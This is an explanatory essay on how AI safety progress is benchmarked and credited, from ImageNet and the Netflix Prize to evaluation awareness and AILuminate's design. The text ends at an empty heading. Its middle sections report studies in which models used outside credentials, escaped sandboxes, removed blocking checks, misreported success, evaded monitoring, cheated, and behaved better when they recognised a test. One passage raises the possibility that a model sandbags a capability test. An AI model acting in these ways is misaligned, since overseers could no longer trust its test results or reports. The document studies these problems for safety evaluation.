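# Crediting and Benchmarking Progress in AI Safety Research

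## How computing ranks and rewards its results

Computer science relies heavily on public tests to judge progress and assign credit. Researchers run rival systems on the same problems and rank them by score. The field also awards prizes, some for reaching a goal that a sponsor announced beforehand and others for work that has held up over years or decades. AI safety research, which studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, has borrowed all of these methods, but the harm a system might do later is much harder to score than its accuracy today.

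The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, for comparing systems or methods. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to the purchase of computers. In the 1960s buyers began to compare vendors' machines on the same prototype tasks, and by 1976 the US government was using libraries of mock programs this way in its procurement. AI researchers later used benchmarks to compare algorithms.

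### The common task method

In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and concluded that researchers had fallen for glamorous theories that did not produce good translations. Funding nearly disappeared for decades. The field recovered in the 1980s under stricter rules. Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, pressed groups in speech recognition and translation to work on the same fixed task and be scored by the same count of errors.

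Researchers call this the common task method, or common task framework. A good example is the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs that began in 2010. Its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describe the set-up in detail in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

1. The organisers publish shared data. For ImageNet this was about 1.2 million photographs, each of which people had labelled by hand with one of 1,000 categories. Every team trains its system on the same examples, so a better score cannot come simply from better data.
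2. Everyone accepts one scoring rule. ImageNet's main rule was top-5 error. A system names five categories for each photograph, and the answer counts as wrong if the correct label is not among the five.
3. The organisers keep the answers to a separate test set hidden. A system can memorise the examples it trained on, so only its score on held-out items (items that the organisers kept back during development) shows whether it can handle new ones.
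4. A referee does the scoring. ImageNet teams ran their own systems on unlabelled test images and sent the resulting labels to an evaluation server. In other versions of the method a team hands over its program and the referee runs it.
5. The referee publishes the results as a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems or methods by benchmark score.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with a deep neural network, a program that learns layers of visual features from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives the winning top-5 error as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the second-best entry. The organisers' table has 16.4% for the same team. The team got 15.3% from a version also trained on extra images from the larger ImageNet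 collection, and 16.4% using only the contest's data. The like-for-like gap was therefore 9.8 percentage points instead of 10.9, which is still very large. The previous year's winner had scored 25.8% on a somewhat different set of categories, so the best of the older methods had barely changed in a year.

At about the same time, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The Toronto result did not really answer that objection. It just made the objection much less interesting to anyone who cared about error rates. The following year 24 teams entered, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of entries used deep networks. The winning error went on falling, and *Introduction to Computer Vision*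 (2026) carries the series to its end:

| Year | Winning top-5 error |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

A trained person misclassifies about 5% of ImageNet images. The organisers retired the classification contest in 2017. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) treats this as normal for a common task: ImageNet had itself replaced MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, once fairly simple programs could read those digits better than people.

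The method's main advantage is that results take little effort to judge. Researchers in speech and translation had been updating their results twice a year, but with a common task they could check an idea every hour. They could also see small improvements, which accounted for most progress. Before the US government set up a shared test for face recognition in 1993, few groups had reported results on a common set of pictures, so nobody could make an informed comparison between them. The approach has since spread widely. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) counts 67 such contests at three language-processing conferences in 2020, and Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* lists applications as different as predicting protein structure and reading ancient scrolls.

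*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends this method of benchmarking, partly because impartial third parties build the data and do the scoring. It also warns that communities which adopt the method can end up optimising one accuracy figure and neglecting everything else they might want from a model.

Top-5 error is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly. The abstract property that a benchmark claims to measure, in this case the ability to recognise objects by sight, is called the construct. A proxy can be good for one construct and poor for another. ImageNet's error rate is decent evidence of how well a system sorts photographs into those 1,000 categories, but many people took it as evidence of progress towards general-purpose AI. Raji and colleagues object to that inference. They accept common tasks that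 are narrow and practical, such as transcribing speech, but argue that a finite collection of pictures, which its makers assembled from what was available, cannot represent visual understanding in general.

A related term, capability, means how well a system performs tasks in general, including harmful ones. Most AI benchmarks measure some part of it.

### Prizes for reaching a target

Leaderboards reward researchers with reputation. A target prize also offers money, which the sponsor pays to whoever first meets a measurable goal stated in advance. The best-known example in computing is the Netflix Prize. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) describes its rules and results.

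Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, opened the contest on 2 October 2006. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 customers had given to some 18,000 films. It offered $1 million for predictions of further ratings that were 10% more accurate than those of its own program, Cinematch. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch's error was 0.9525, so the goal was 0.8572.

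Contestants had to predict about 2.8 million ratings that Netflix had withheld and split at random into two halves, without revealing which ratings were in which half. The leaderboard showed each team's error on the "quiz" half, but only the "test" half counted for the prize. Teams could upload predictions once a day, according to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. A team that kept adjusting its program to the leaderboard could have fitted the quiz ratings by trial and error, but it would have had no such feedback on the test ratings.

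More than 50,000 contestants competed for the Netflix Prize, which took almost three years to win. On 26 July 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted predictions with a test error of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. Twenty minutes later a rival team, The Ensemble, matched that score. The Ensemble led by 0.0001 on the public leaderboard, but the rules ranked teams by their error on the test half of the held-out data, to four decimal places. The two teams therefore tied, and the prize money went to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos for submitting first.

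Netflix never used the winning system, as Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* (2012) reported. It did use parts of an earlier entry, which had won a $50,000 Progress Prize after the first year for an improvement of 8.43%. The winners of that prize had spent more than 2,000 hours on the entry, which combined 107 algorithms. When customers received DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that they had watched a film. Ratings mattered much less once people streamed films and Netflix could see what they watched. Netflix also cancelled a planned second contest for fear of legal trouble, after two researchers argued that someone might be able to identify customers in the supposedly anonymous data.

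The prize produced a good deal of published research and some code that Netflix kept, so it would be too harsh to call it a failure. But Netflix paid for what the rule specified, lower error in predicting star ratings, and no entry could show whether that was worth having. Like a leaderboard, a target prize needs a measure that competitors accept. Its sponsor must also set a goal on that measure that is hard but possible, and be content to pay when somebody reaches it. Feuerverger and colleagues think that 10% was close to the best anyone could do with this data, and that Netflix was somewhat lucky to set the target there.

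### Awards for work that has lasted

For other awards, a committee judges the importance of finished work without needing a measure or a goal. It can do this only after enough time has passed for the importance to show.

The A.M. Turing Award is the main career award of this kind. It carries $1 million, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives it for technical contributions "of lasting and major technical importance to the computing field". Communications of the ACM's *ACM A.M. Turing Award Nominations Solicited*, the call for the 2008 award, let long-term influence count but asked for one outstanding achievement as the principal claim. The award can come decades after the work it recognizes. The 2025 award went to Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard, the founders of quantum information science. Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Congratulations to 2025 ACM A.M. Turing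 Award Recipients* traces their work back to a method for exchanging secret keys that they published in 1984.

The $5,000 Gödel Prize goes to a paper or series of papers in theoretical computer science. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) sponsors it jointly with an ACM group. The EATCS call for nominations, *The Gödel Prize 2026*, admits only work whose main results first appeared in 2013 or later and that a refereed journal had published by the end of 2025. A nominator must explain the paper's significance and supply support from at least two members of the scientific community. The committee may split the prize or name no winner.

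EATCS's *Gödel Prize (together with ACM SIGACT)* lists Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors as the winners for 2026. They had shown how to solve a broad class of statistical problems efficiently even when someone has corrupted part of the data. According to UC San Diego, they presented the work in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2019, so the prize came about ten years after the first presentation. Many computing conferences also give a test-of-time award to a paper from their own proceedings of roughly a decade earlier. Some awards cover a longer period, such as EACSL's *Alonzo Church Award* for logic and computation, which accepts papers from the past 25 years.

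These awards can recognise work that no leaderboard would pick up, such as a proof, or a definition that other people found they needed. But an award that arrives ten or forty years after the work can't help a funder decide which of this year's projects to support.

### What AI safety research produces

AI safety research tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether from accidents, misuse, or systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Work on the last problem is usually called alignment, and it tries to make a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. The field draws on machine learning, but also on security, mathematics and philosophy, and it produces quite different kinds of results.

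Some results in AI safety research are methods, such as a training technique that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably. Others are measurements, such as how often a model deceives its users, or demonstrations that a safeguard breaks or that a model misbehaves under conditions nobody had tried. Researchers also prove theorems about what follows from stated assumptions about an AI system, and make conceptual arguments to identify a problem or explain why a plausible solution would not work.

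Of these, methods fit the common task framework most easily, because two teams can apply two methods to the same model and compare scores. A measurement is more like a tool for scoring entries than an entry itself. A single convincing demonstration of failure can matter a great deal without having a score. Theorems and conceptual arguments are more like the work that the Gödel Prize rewards, but a funder worried about systems that companies are building now may not want to wait a decade for that work to be judged.

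People who wanted to support the field ran into this problem early. *Progress and Prizes in AI Alignment* is a 2017 forum post by someone who had decided to give money to alignment research but could find essentially no work comparing the organisations that did it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest of these organisations, had recently announced a theoretical research agenda. Even the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder whose staff shared much of the institute's outlook, could not decide whether that agenda was promising or useless.

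The post argued that even an imperfect way of evaluating progress would direct money and talented people to the groups making the most headway, and would allow outsiders to compete. Its example of open competition was the XPrize Foundation, which runs prizes for feats such as landing a rover on the Moon. By the post's estimate, competitors for such prizes often spend a combined two to ten times the prize money. People with very different ideas can enter because the rules specify only the goal. According to the post, AI safety had no XPrize because a fair contest needs a goal as clear as building the cheapest spaceship that can carry three people to 100 km and fly again within two weeks, and nobody seemed close to writing one for alignment. The post ended by asking readers for ideas.

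In 2022 Duan argued for benchmarks rather than prizes. AI safety had few benchmarks, while most subfields of machine learning had plenty, and Duan did not expect good ones to arrive quickly enough without a deliberate effort. Duan proposed that safety researchers and people working on AI governance immediately start building the capacity to make benchmarks, before deciding what all of the benchmarks should measure.

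## Why progress in safety is harder to measure than performance

The difficult part of Duan's plan is deciding what a safety benchmark should measure. The ImageNet organisers could rank programs by counting errors because every entry made thousands of harmless ones. The failures that safety researchers most want to prevent may happen only once in a million uses, and even a single failure could be unacceptable.

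### Rare failures

Suppose that a company tests an AI model 1,000 times for some dangerous behaviour, such as deleting a user's files without permission, and never sees it. The model might still do it often enough to matter. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failure in one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still fits the clean record tolerably well is the one at which such a record would come up only 5% of the time:

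(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 trials can't establish that. The company would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day. If one failure occurred during testing, it would need about 4.7 million trials in total.

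Improvements are hard to detect for the same reason. Suppose an old program misreads 40% of photographs and a new one misreads 20%. Testing each program on about 80 photographs gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Now suppose a new safeguard also halves a failure rate, but from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. To have the same chance of detecting the difference at that significance level, researchers would need nearly half a million trials with the safeguard and as many without it. A benchmark with a few thousand items would have almost no chance of detecting the improvement.

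Common failures are much easier to track. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software over many steps. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. That is roughly 170 cases of each, enough to compare with next year's agents. If Zhang had found no cases, the true rate could still have been as high as one session in 2,900, by the rule of three. Most data of this kind also stay with the developers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has pointed out that laboratories usually can't show user conversations to outside researchers because the conversations are private.

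The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand prompts that one team wrote from a dozen templates carry much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Users will also put a model in situations no tester thought of. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives gaps in coverage and unrepresentative test cases as two reasons why test results before release may not match behaviour after it.

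Developers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (early December 2026) describes giving AI agents a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. The agents change the task, watch what the model does and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible when thousands of ordinary trials would have missed it. But the number of failures found depends on how hard the agents look, so it doesn't measure how often users will encounter them.

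### Proxies and the missing feedback loop

More trials help only if each one tests the right thing. People most want to know whether a very capable model would do something seriously harmful if it had the chance. Testing this directly would mean giving the model real power over real systems, which nobody can responsibly do. OpenAI adds that nobody can put a model into every environment it might meet, "so we rely on proxies".

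In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute worry mainly about AI agents that do alignment research, but much of their argument applies equally to human researchers. They discuss proxies for safety such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. These can all produce sound measurements, but someone must then judge what the measurements imply about a more capable model in a situation where it could do real damage.

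That judgement is an example of what they call a fuzzy task, one that lacks clear criteria for success, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. It is hard to specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one easily. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much in that case, because they tend to make the same mistake.

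Capability researchers can mostly avoid these tasks. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can run the same loop on a proxy, but they still have to decide whether a gain on the proxy is a gain in safety.

Other sciences have managed with poor judgement for long periods because later experiments corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel through. Most accepted it on little evidence and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the mistake may be the release of a dangerous model that everyone thought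 was safe. Physicists wasted some effort on the aether but could still revise their theory, whereas people might not survive the release of such a model to correct their mistake.

This argument is strong for catastrophic failures but weaker for ordinary ones. After a series of incidents, OpenAI had to pause internal use of a new model built for long tasks. It turned the observed failures into tests and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. So a feedback loop exists for failures that a company notices and survives. Another hard-to-supervise question, which is very important, is whether lessons from those failures carry over to much worse ones.

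### Tests that miss the same models

Developers run several kinds of test rather than relying on a single proxy, and combine the results into what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. Passing several tests is stronger evidence of safety than passing one, but how much stronger depends on whether the tests give wrong results for different reasons.

Suppose three tests each miss 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss the same dangerous model 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each test's misses come from one flaw that all three share, that flaw alone lets 5% of dangerous models pass every test. The other misses rarely coincide and add only about 0.01 percentage points. About fifty times as many dangerous models now pass all three tests, although each test's error rate is still 10%. Adding more tests with the same flaw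 would never bring the share that passes below 5%.

The difference matters to someone deciding whether to release a model. Suppose that before the tests they believed the model had a 1 in 5 chance of being dangerous, and that a safe model always passes. Three independent passes should reduce their estimate of the danger to about 1 in 4,000, but three passes with the shared flaw should reduce it only to about 1 in 80.

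Bowkis and colleagues expect shared flaws to be common, since research projects share assumptions and methods, and researchers share biases. For example, OpenAI runs fixed sets of test tasks and also replays real conversations with a new model, using another model to simulate the replies of any software tools. The two methods seem to provide quite different kinds of evidence, but in both, the model can find signs that the situation is artificial. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in the simulated replies can reveal this in the replays.

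Measuring the overlap directly would take a large collection of models known to be dangerous, so that researchers could count how often the tests miss the same ones. Model organisms can partly substitute for such a collection, but they only have the flaws that somebody thought to put in. In practice, people combine the evidence by judgement. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on each new model and then decides whether it has crossed a risk threshold, without making clear what result would have counted as crossing it. The commentator nonetheless thinks most of these decisions have been good.

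### Evaluation awareness

The best-documented flaw that safety tests share is that models can often recognise them. This ability, called evaluation awareness, can change how a model behaves. In an early measurement from 2025, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. On transcripts of agents at work, it scored 0.95, against 0.996 for people. Models picked up on formatting and made-up web pages, and some named the benchmark. The models also guessed "test" too often.

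A model's safety score can improve only because the model recognises more of its tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 20% of its tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.2%. If its successor recognises 80% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate is 2.8%. The measured rate has fallen by about two-thirds, but the new model misbehaves as often as the old one in real use.

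In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to read and reason about rules against deceiving people before acting. They counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information. The rate in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the training also made the model's written reasoning more explicit about being in a test. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

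Anthropic tried to measure how much evaluation awareness affected the test results of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which called out its testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the company suppressed the patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent that a test was artificial. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part, but not all, of the improvement. This is about the most useful kind of answer available, but getting it requires access to the model's internals and depends on suppressing the right patterns.

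Developers can also increase evaluation awareness without meaning to. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined the part of o3's training that was meant only to make it more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Between the end of that stage and release, misbehaviour in a test of whether the model would falsify a log fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing that kind of reasoning down.

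A model can register a difference between tests and real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier, using only the models' internal activity, could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. It also notes that developers measure evaluation awareness in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare.

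The newest Claude models illustrate the difficulty of measuring safety progress. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But both new versions also expressed suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model.

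cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives figures from a separate set of audits in which Anthropic looked at the models' internal activity. They count how often awareness of a test seemed to shape something the model chose to do. Three models have figures for both measures:

| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Audits in which test awareness shaped a choice |
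| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are almost equal on awareness, yet Mythos 5.1 broke the sandbox rules about six times as often, so growing awareness probably doesn't fully explain the lower rates. But the two columns come from different tests, and a model may recognise one kind of test more easily than another. As cheema complains, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even whether it makes that behaviour better or worse.

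A small experiment suggests that telling Fable 5.2 it is being benchmarked can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with an easy way to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. On peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Yet peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The work took a couple of days, the before-and-after comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls it all very tentative.

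OpenAI's latest results suggest that tests can make models look less safe than they are, whereas the evidence above suggests the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether agents respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae reports that success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. It also reports that the models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

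Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation is what the models thought was being tested. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect the warning, it did so 61.3% of the time. In some runs, the model instead thought it was being tested on resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, which would make it right to ignore a suspicious warning. The success rate in those runs was 22.8%. In a follow-up experiment, telling the model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective improved its results considerably, and telling it the wrong one made them considerably worse. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models is a small sample.

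In December, OpenAI discussed this result and sensibly concluded that evaluation awareness can make misbehaviour look either rarer or more common than it is. It also noted that models which did better in the test tended to do better in real use. A test can apparently be wrong about how often models misbehave and still rank them roughly correctly. That makes it useful for comparing two models, but not much help in deciding whether the better one is safe enough. OpenAI also expects the problem to grow, because an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

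Researchers don't yet agree on how much evaluation awareness matters. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's behaviour changes little when it says it is in a test. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give any alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

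### Surveys and counts of effort

If test scores are this hard to interpret, we could instead ask experts how much of the problem they think is solved. In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss the future of AI safety, and all of them wrote down when they expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Very few had ever worked out when they expected alignment to be solved, and those who gave a date put it around 2037. A proposal that followed the meeting was to ask 15 recognised experts whether a particular solution would make advanced AI good for humanity, and to look for an average confidence above a threshold such as 85%.

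Experts who estimate progress in AI safety get almost no feedback on whether they are right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who thinks that alignment is 30% solved may never find out, and two people who both answer 30% may have different problems in mind. Experts also disagree so widely that an average would mostly reflect who answered the survey. By 2022, published estimates of the chance that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe ranged from 0.00002% to 90%. The answers are not independent either, because experts read the same papers and rely on the same tests. If those tests share a flaw, averaging a hundred opinions will not remove it. Surveys are more useful for narrower questions that respondents know about firsthand, such as which results have changed how they work.

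Effort is easier to measure than opinion. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI systems have taken over AI research and development, and of the consequences. Several measure inputs: how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, what it uses its computing power for, and how much of its research spending goes on capital. Others record how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls, or how well human review catches errors. Companies can track headcount, computing power and the capital share fairly easily, but recording researchers' time takes somewhat more work.

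Chan and colleagues designed these measures to track automation, and they would be poor measures of how much of safety is solved. A company can double its safety staff and learn nothing, or double it just by giving existing engineers new job titles. Headcount becomes especially hard to interpret as AI systems do more of the work, since a smaller team may be producing more research or just checking less of it. Still, input measures can show neglect. If a company puts nearly all of its computing power into capability and almost none into safety, it is reasonable to doubt that safety is keeping up, whatever the company's safety test scores are.

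The proposal also asks companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research, using tests of AI systems on research tasks and surveys of staff. This comes closer to measuring progress, but safety itself remains hard to measure. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up for this reason, and note that models may hide their misbehaviour. A survey could establish that safety researchers finish twice as many experiments as they used to without establishing that the experiments have made anyone safer.

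### Capability benchmarks use proxies too

Many of these difficulties arguably apply to capability benchmarks too, although safety benchmarks also have shortcomings of their own. ImageNet's error rate was also a proxy, and people read far too much into it. Chan and colleagues say that current benchmarks of AI research ability mostly test software engineering, and that higher scores may not translate into higher productivity at a real company. Evaluation awareness can also distort capability scores. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 Risk Report that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release.

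For everyday failures, measuring safety differs from measuring performance only in degree. If a coding model has excellent scores but writes bad code, its users will notice fairly soon, and the developer can correct both the model and the benchmark. Much the same can happen when an agent falsely claims to have finished a job. Zhang could count such cases in real sessions, and OpenAI could turn its incidents into better tests. Feedback gets weaker as failures become rarer or models get better at hiding them. As failures become more harmful, learning from them also means more harm has been done. If a failure would be impossible to recover from, the decision has to rest on proxies alone, because waiting for feedback is not an option.

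A high score is also harder to fake on a capability test than on a safety test, regardless of how rare or harmful the failures are. A model that recognises a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems, unless it has memorised the answers, so a high score is good evidence that it can do mathematics. But any capable model that recognises a safety test can behave well until the test ends, so a high score is weaker evidence that it will behave well afterwards.

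## How a safety benchmark turns a harm into a score

When someone tells a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves, the reply can encourage them, help them, or do neither. A safety benchmark turns thousands of such replies into one score. Its makers decide what counts as harm, which situations to test, how to word the prompts, who should judge the replies and how to combine the verdicts. A mistake in any of these decisions can change the score, and readers can't detect it from the score alone.

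AILuminate is a useful benchmark to follow through these stages because its makers documented most of their decisions. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that grew out of a project to compare the speed of machine-learning hardware and software, built it with the AI Verify Foundation, which develops tools for testing AI. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 categories of hazardous content, including suicide and self-harm.

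Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" alongside words such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming", and removed irrelevant papers by hand. They classified the benchmarks in batches, with one researcher classifying each benchmark and another checking the result. After 160 benchmarks, new batches had stopped revealing new kinds of design or flaw, and they continued to 210 to make sure. This is a good way to find out which weaknesses exist, but the 210 are not a random sample, so the counts are only a rough guide to how common each weakness is. Yu and colleagues also describe the counts as indicative.

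### Defining the harm

AILuminate's written standard forbids replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse" intentional self-harm, including suicide, self-injury and disordered eating. It allows a chatbot to give information about suicide. It even allows a chatbot to encourage smoking or extreme sports, because people don't do those things to hurt themselves.

The definition is fairly easy to apply, but it leaves a lot out. A cold or useless reply to a suicidal teenager passes, since it doesn't encourage anything. The definition is therefore closer to "avoids hazardous content" than to "is safe for someone in distress". Ghosh and colleagues say they did not develop their categories to assess the risk of actual harm. They call a potential source of harm a "hazard", and use "risk" for the combination of an event's probability and its severity.

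Benchmark makers also simplify definitions so that judges can apply them. In AILuminate's category for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, a reply passes if it contains a disclaimer, and under the standard, judges are not supposed to check whether the advice is true. A dangerously wrong answer about a drug dose could pass if it told the user to consult a doctor.

Defining a harm always involves someone's values. An international team wrote AILuminate's standard, but it follows US cultural norms and had no public comment period. Users of many other benchmarks have even less information about the basis for the definitions. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks in the review explicitly base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

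According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of the construct, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. A test that asks a chatbot for help with self-harm has obvious face validity, but its content validity is weaker because nobody tests what happens when a user becomes more desperate over weeks of conversation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers can also use statistics to test what scores measure, for example by checking that different tests of the same construct agree.

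### Choosing the situations

AILuminate sends the chatbot one message and judges its reply. The message comes from one of two imagined users. The "naive" user is malicious or vulnerable and directly asks for something hazardous. The "knowledgeable" user knows a little about AI safeguards and offers a misleading excuse, such as being a safety researcher. MLCommons left out a third type, the expert who studies a particular model and adapts each attempt to its last reply. Ghosh and colleagues say such a user would get substantially more unsafe replies.

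Single-message tests are easy to run and compare across models, but they miss any harm that develops only over a conversation, such as a chatbot gradually coming to agree with a user's hopelessness. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 use only single-turn tests.

Yu and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by whether testers are looking for a risk and whether anyone understands it:

| Type of risk | What the benchmark tests | Benchmarks |
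| --- | --- | --- |
| Known knowns | Documented failures, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 |
| Known unknowns | New forms of a risk that people already expect | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that other researchers understand but safety testers tend to overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody predicted | 2 |

AILuminate belongs in the first row. Some imbalance is unavoidable, since nobody can write fixed questions about a failure they haven't thought of. But a benchmark that covers only known risks can't support a claim that a model is generally safe, and its makers should say so. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly state such gaps.

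### Writing the prompts

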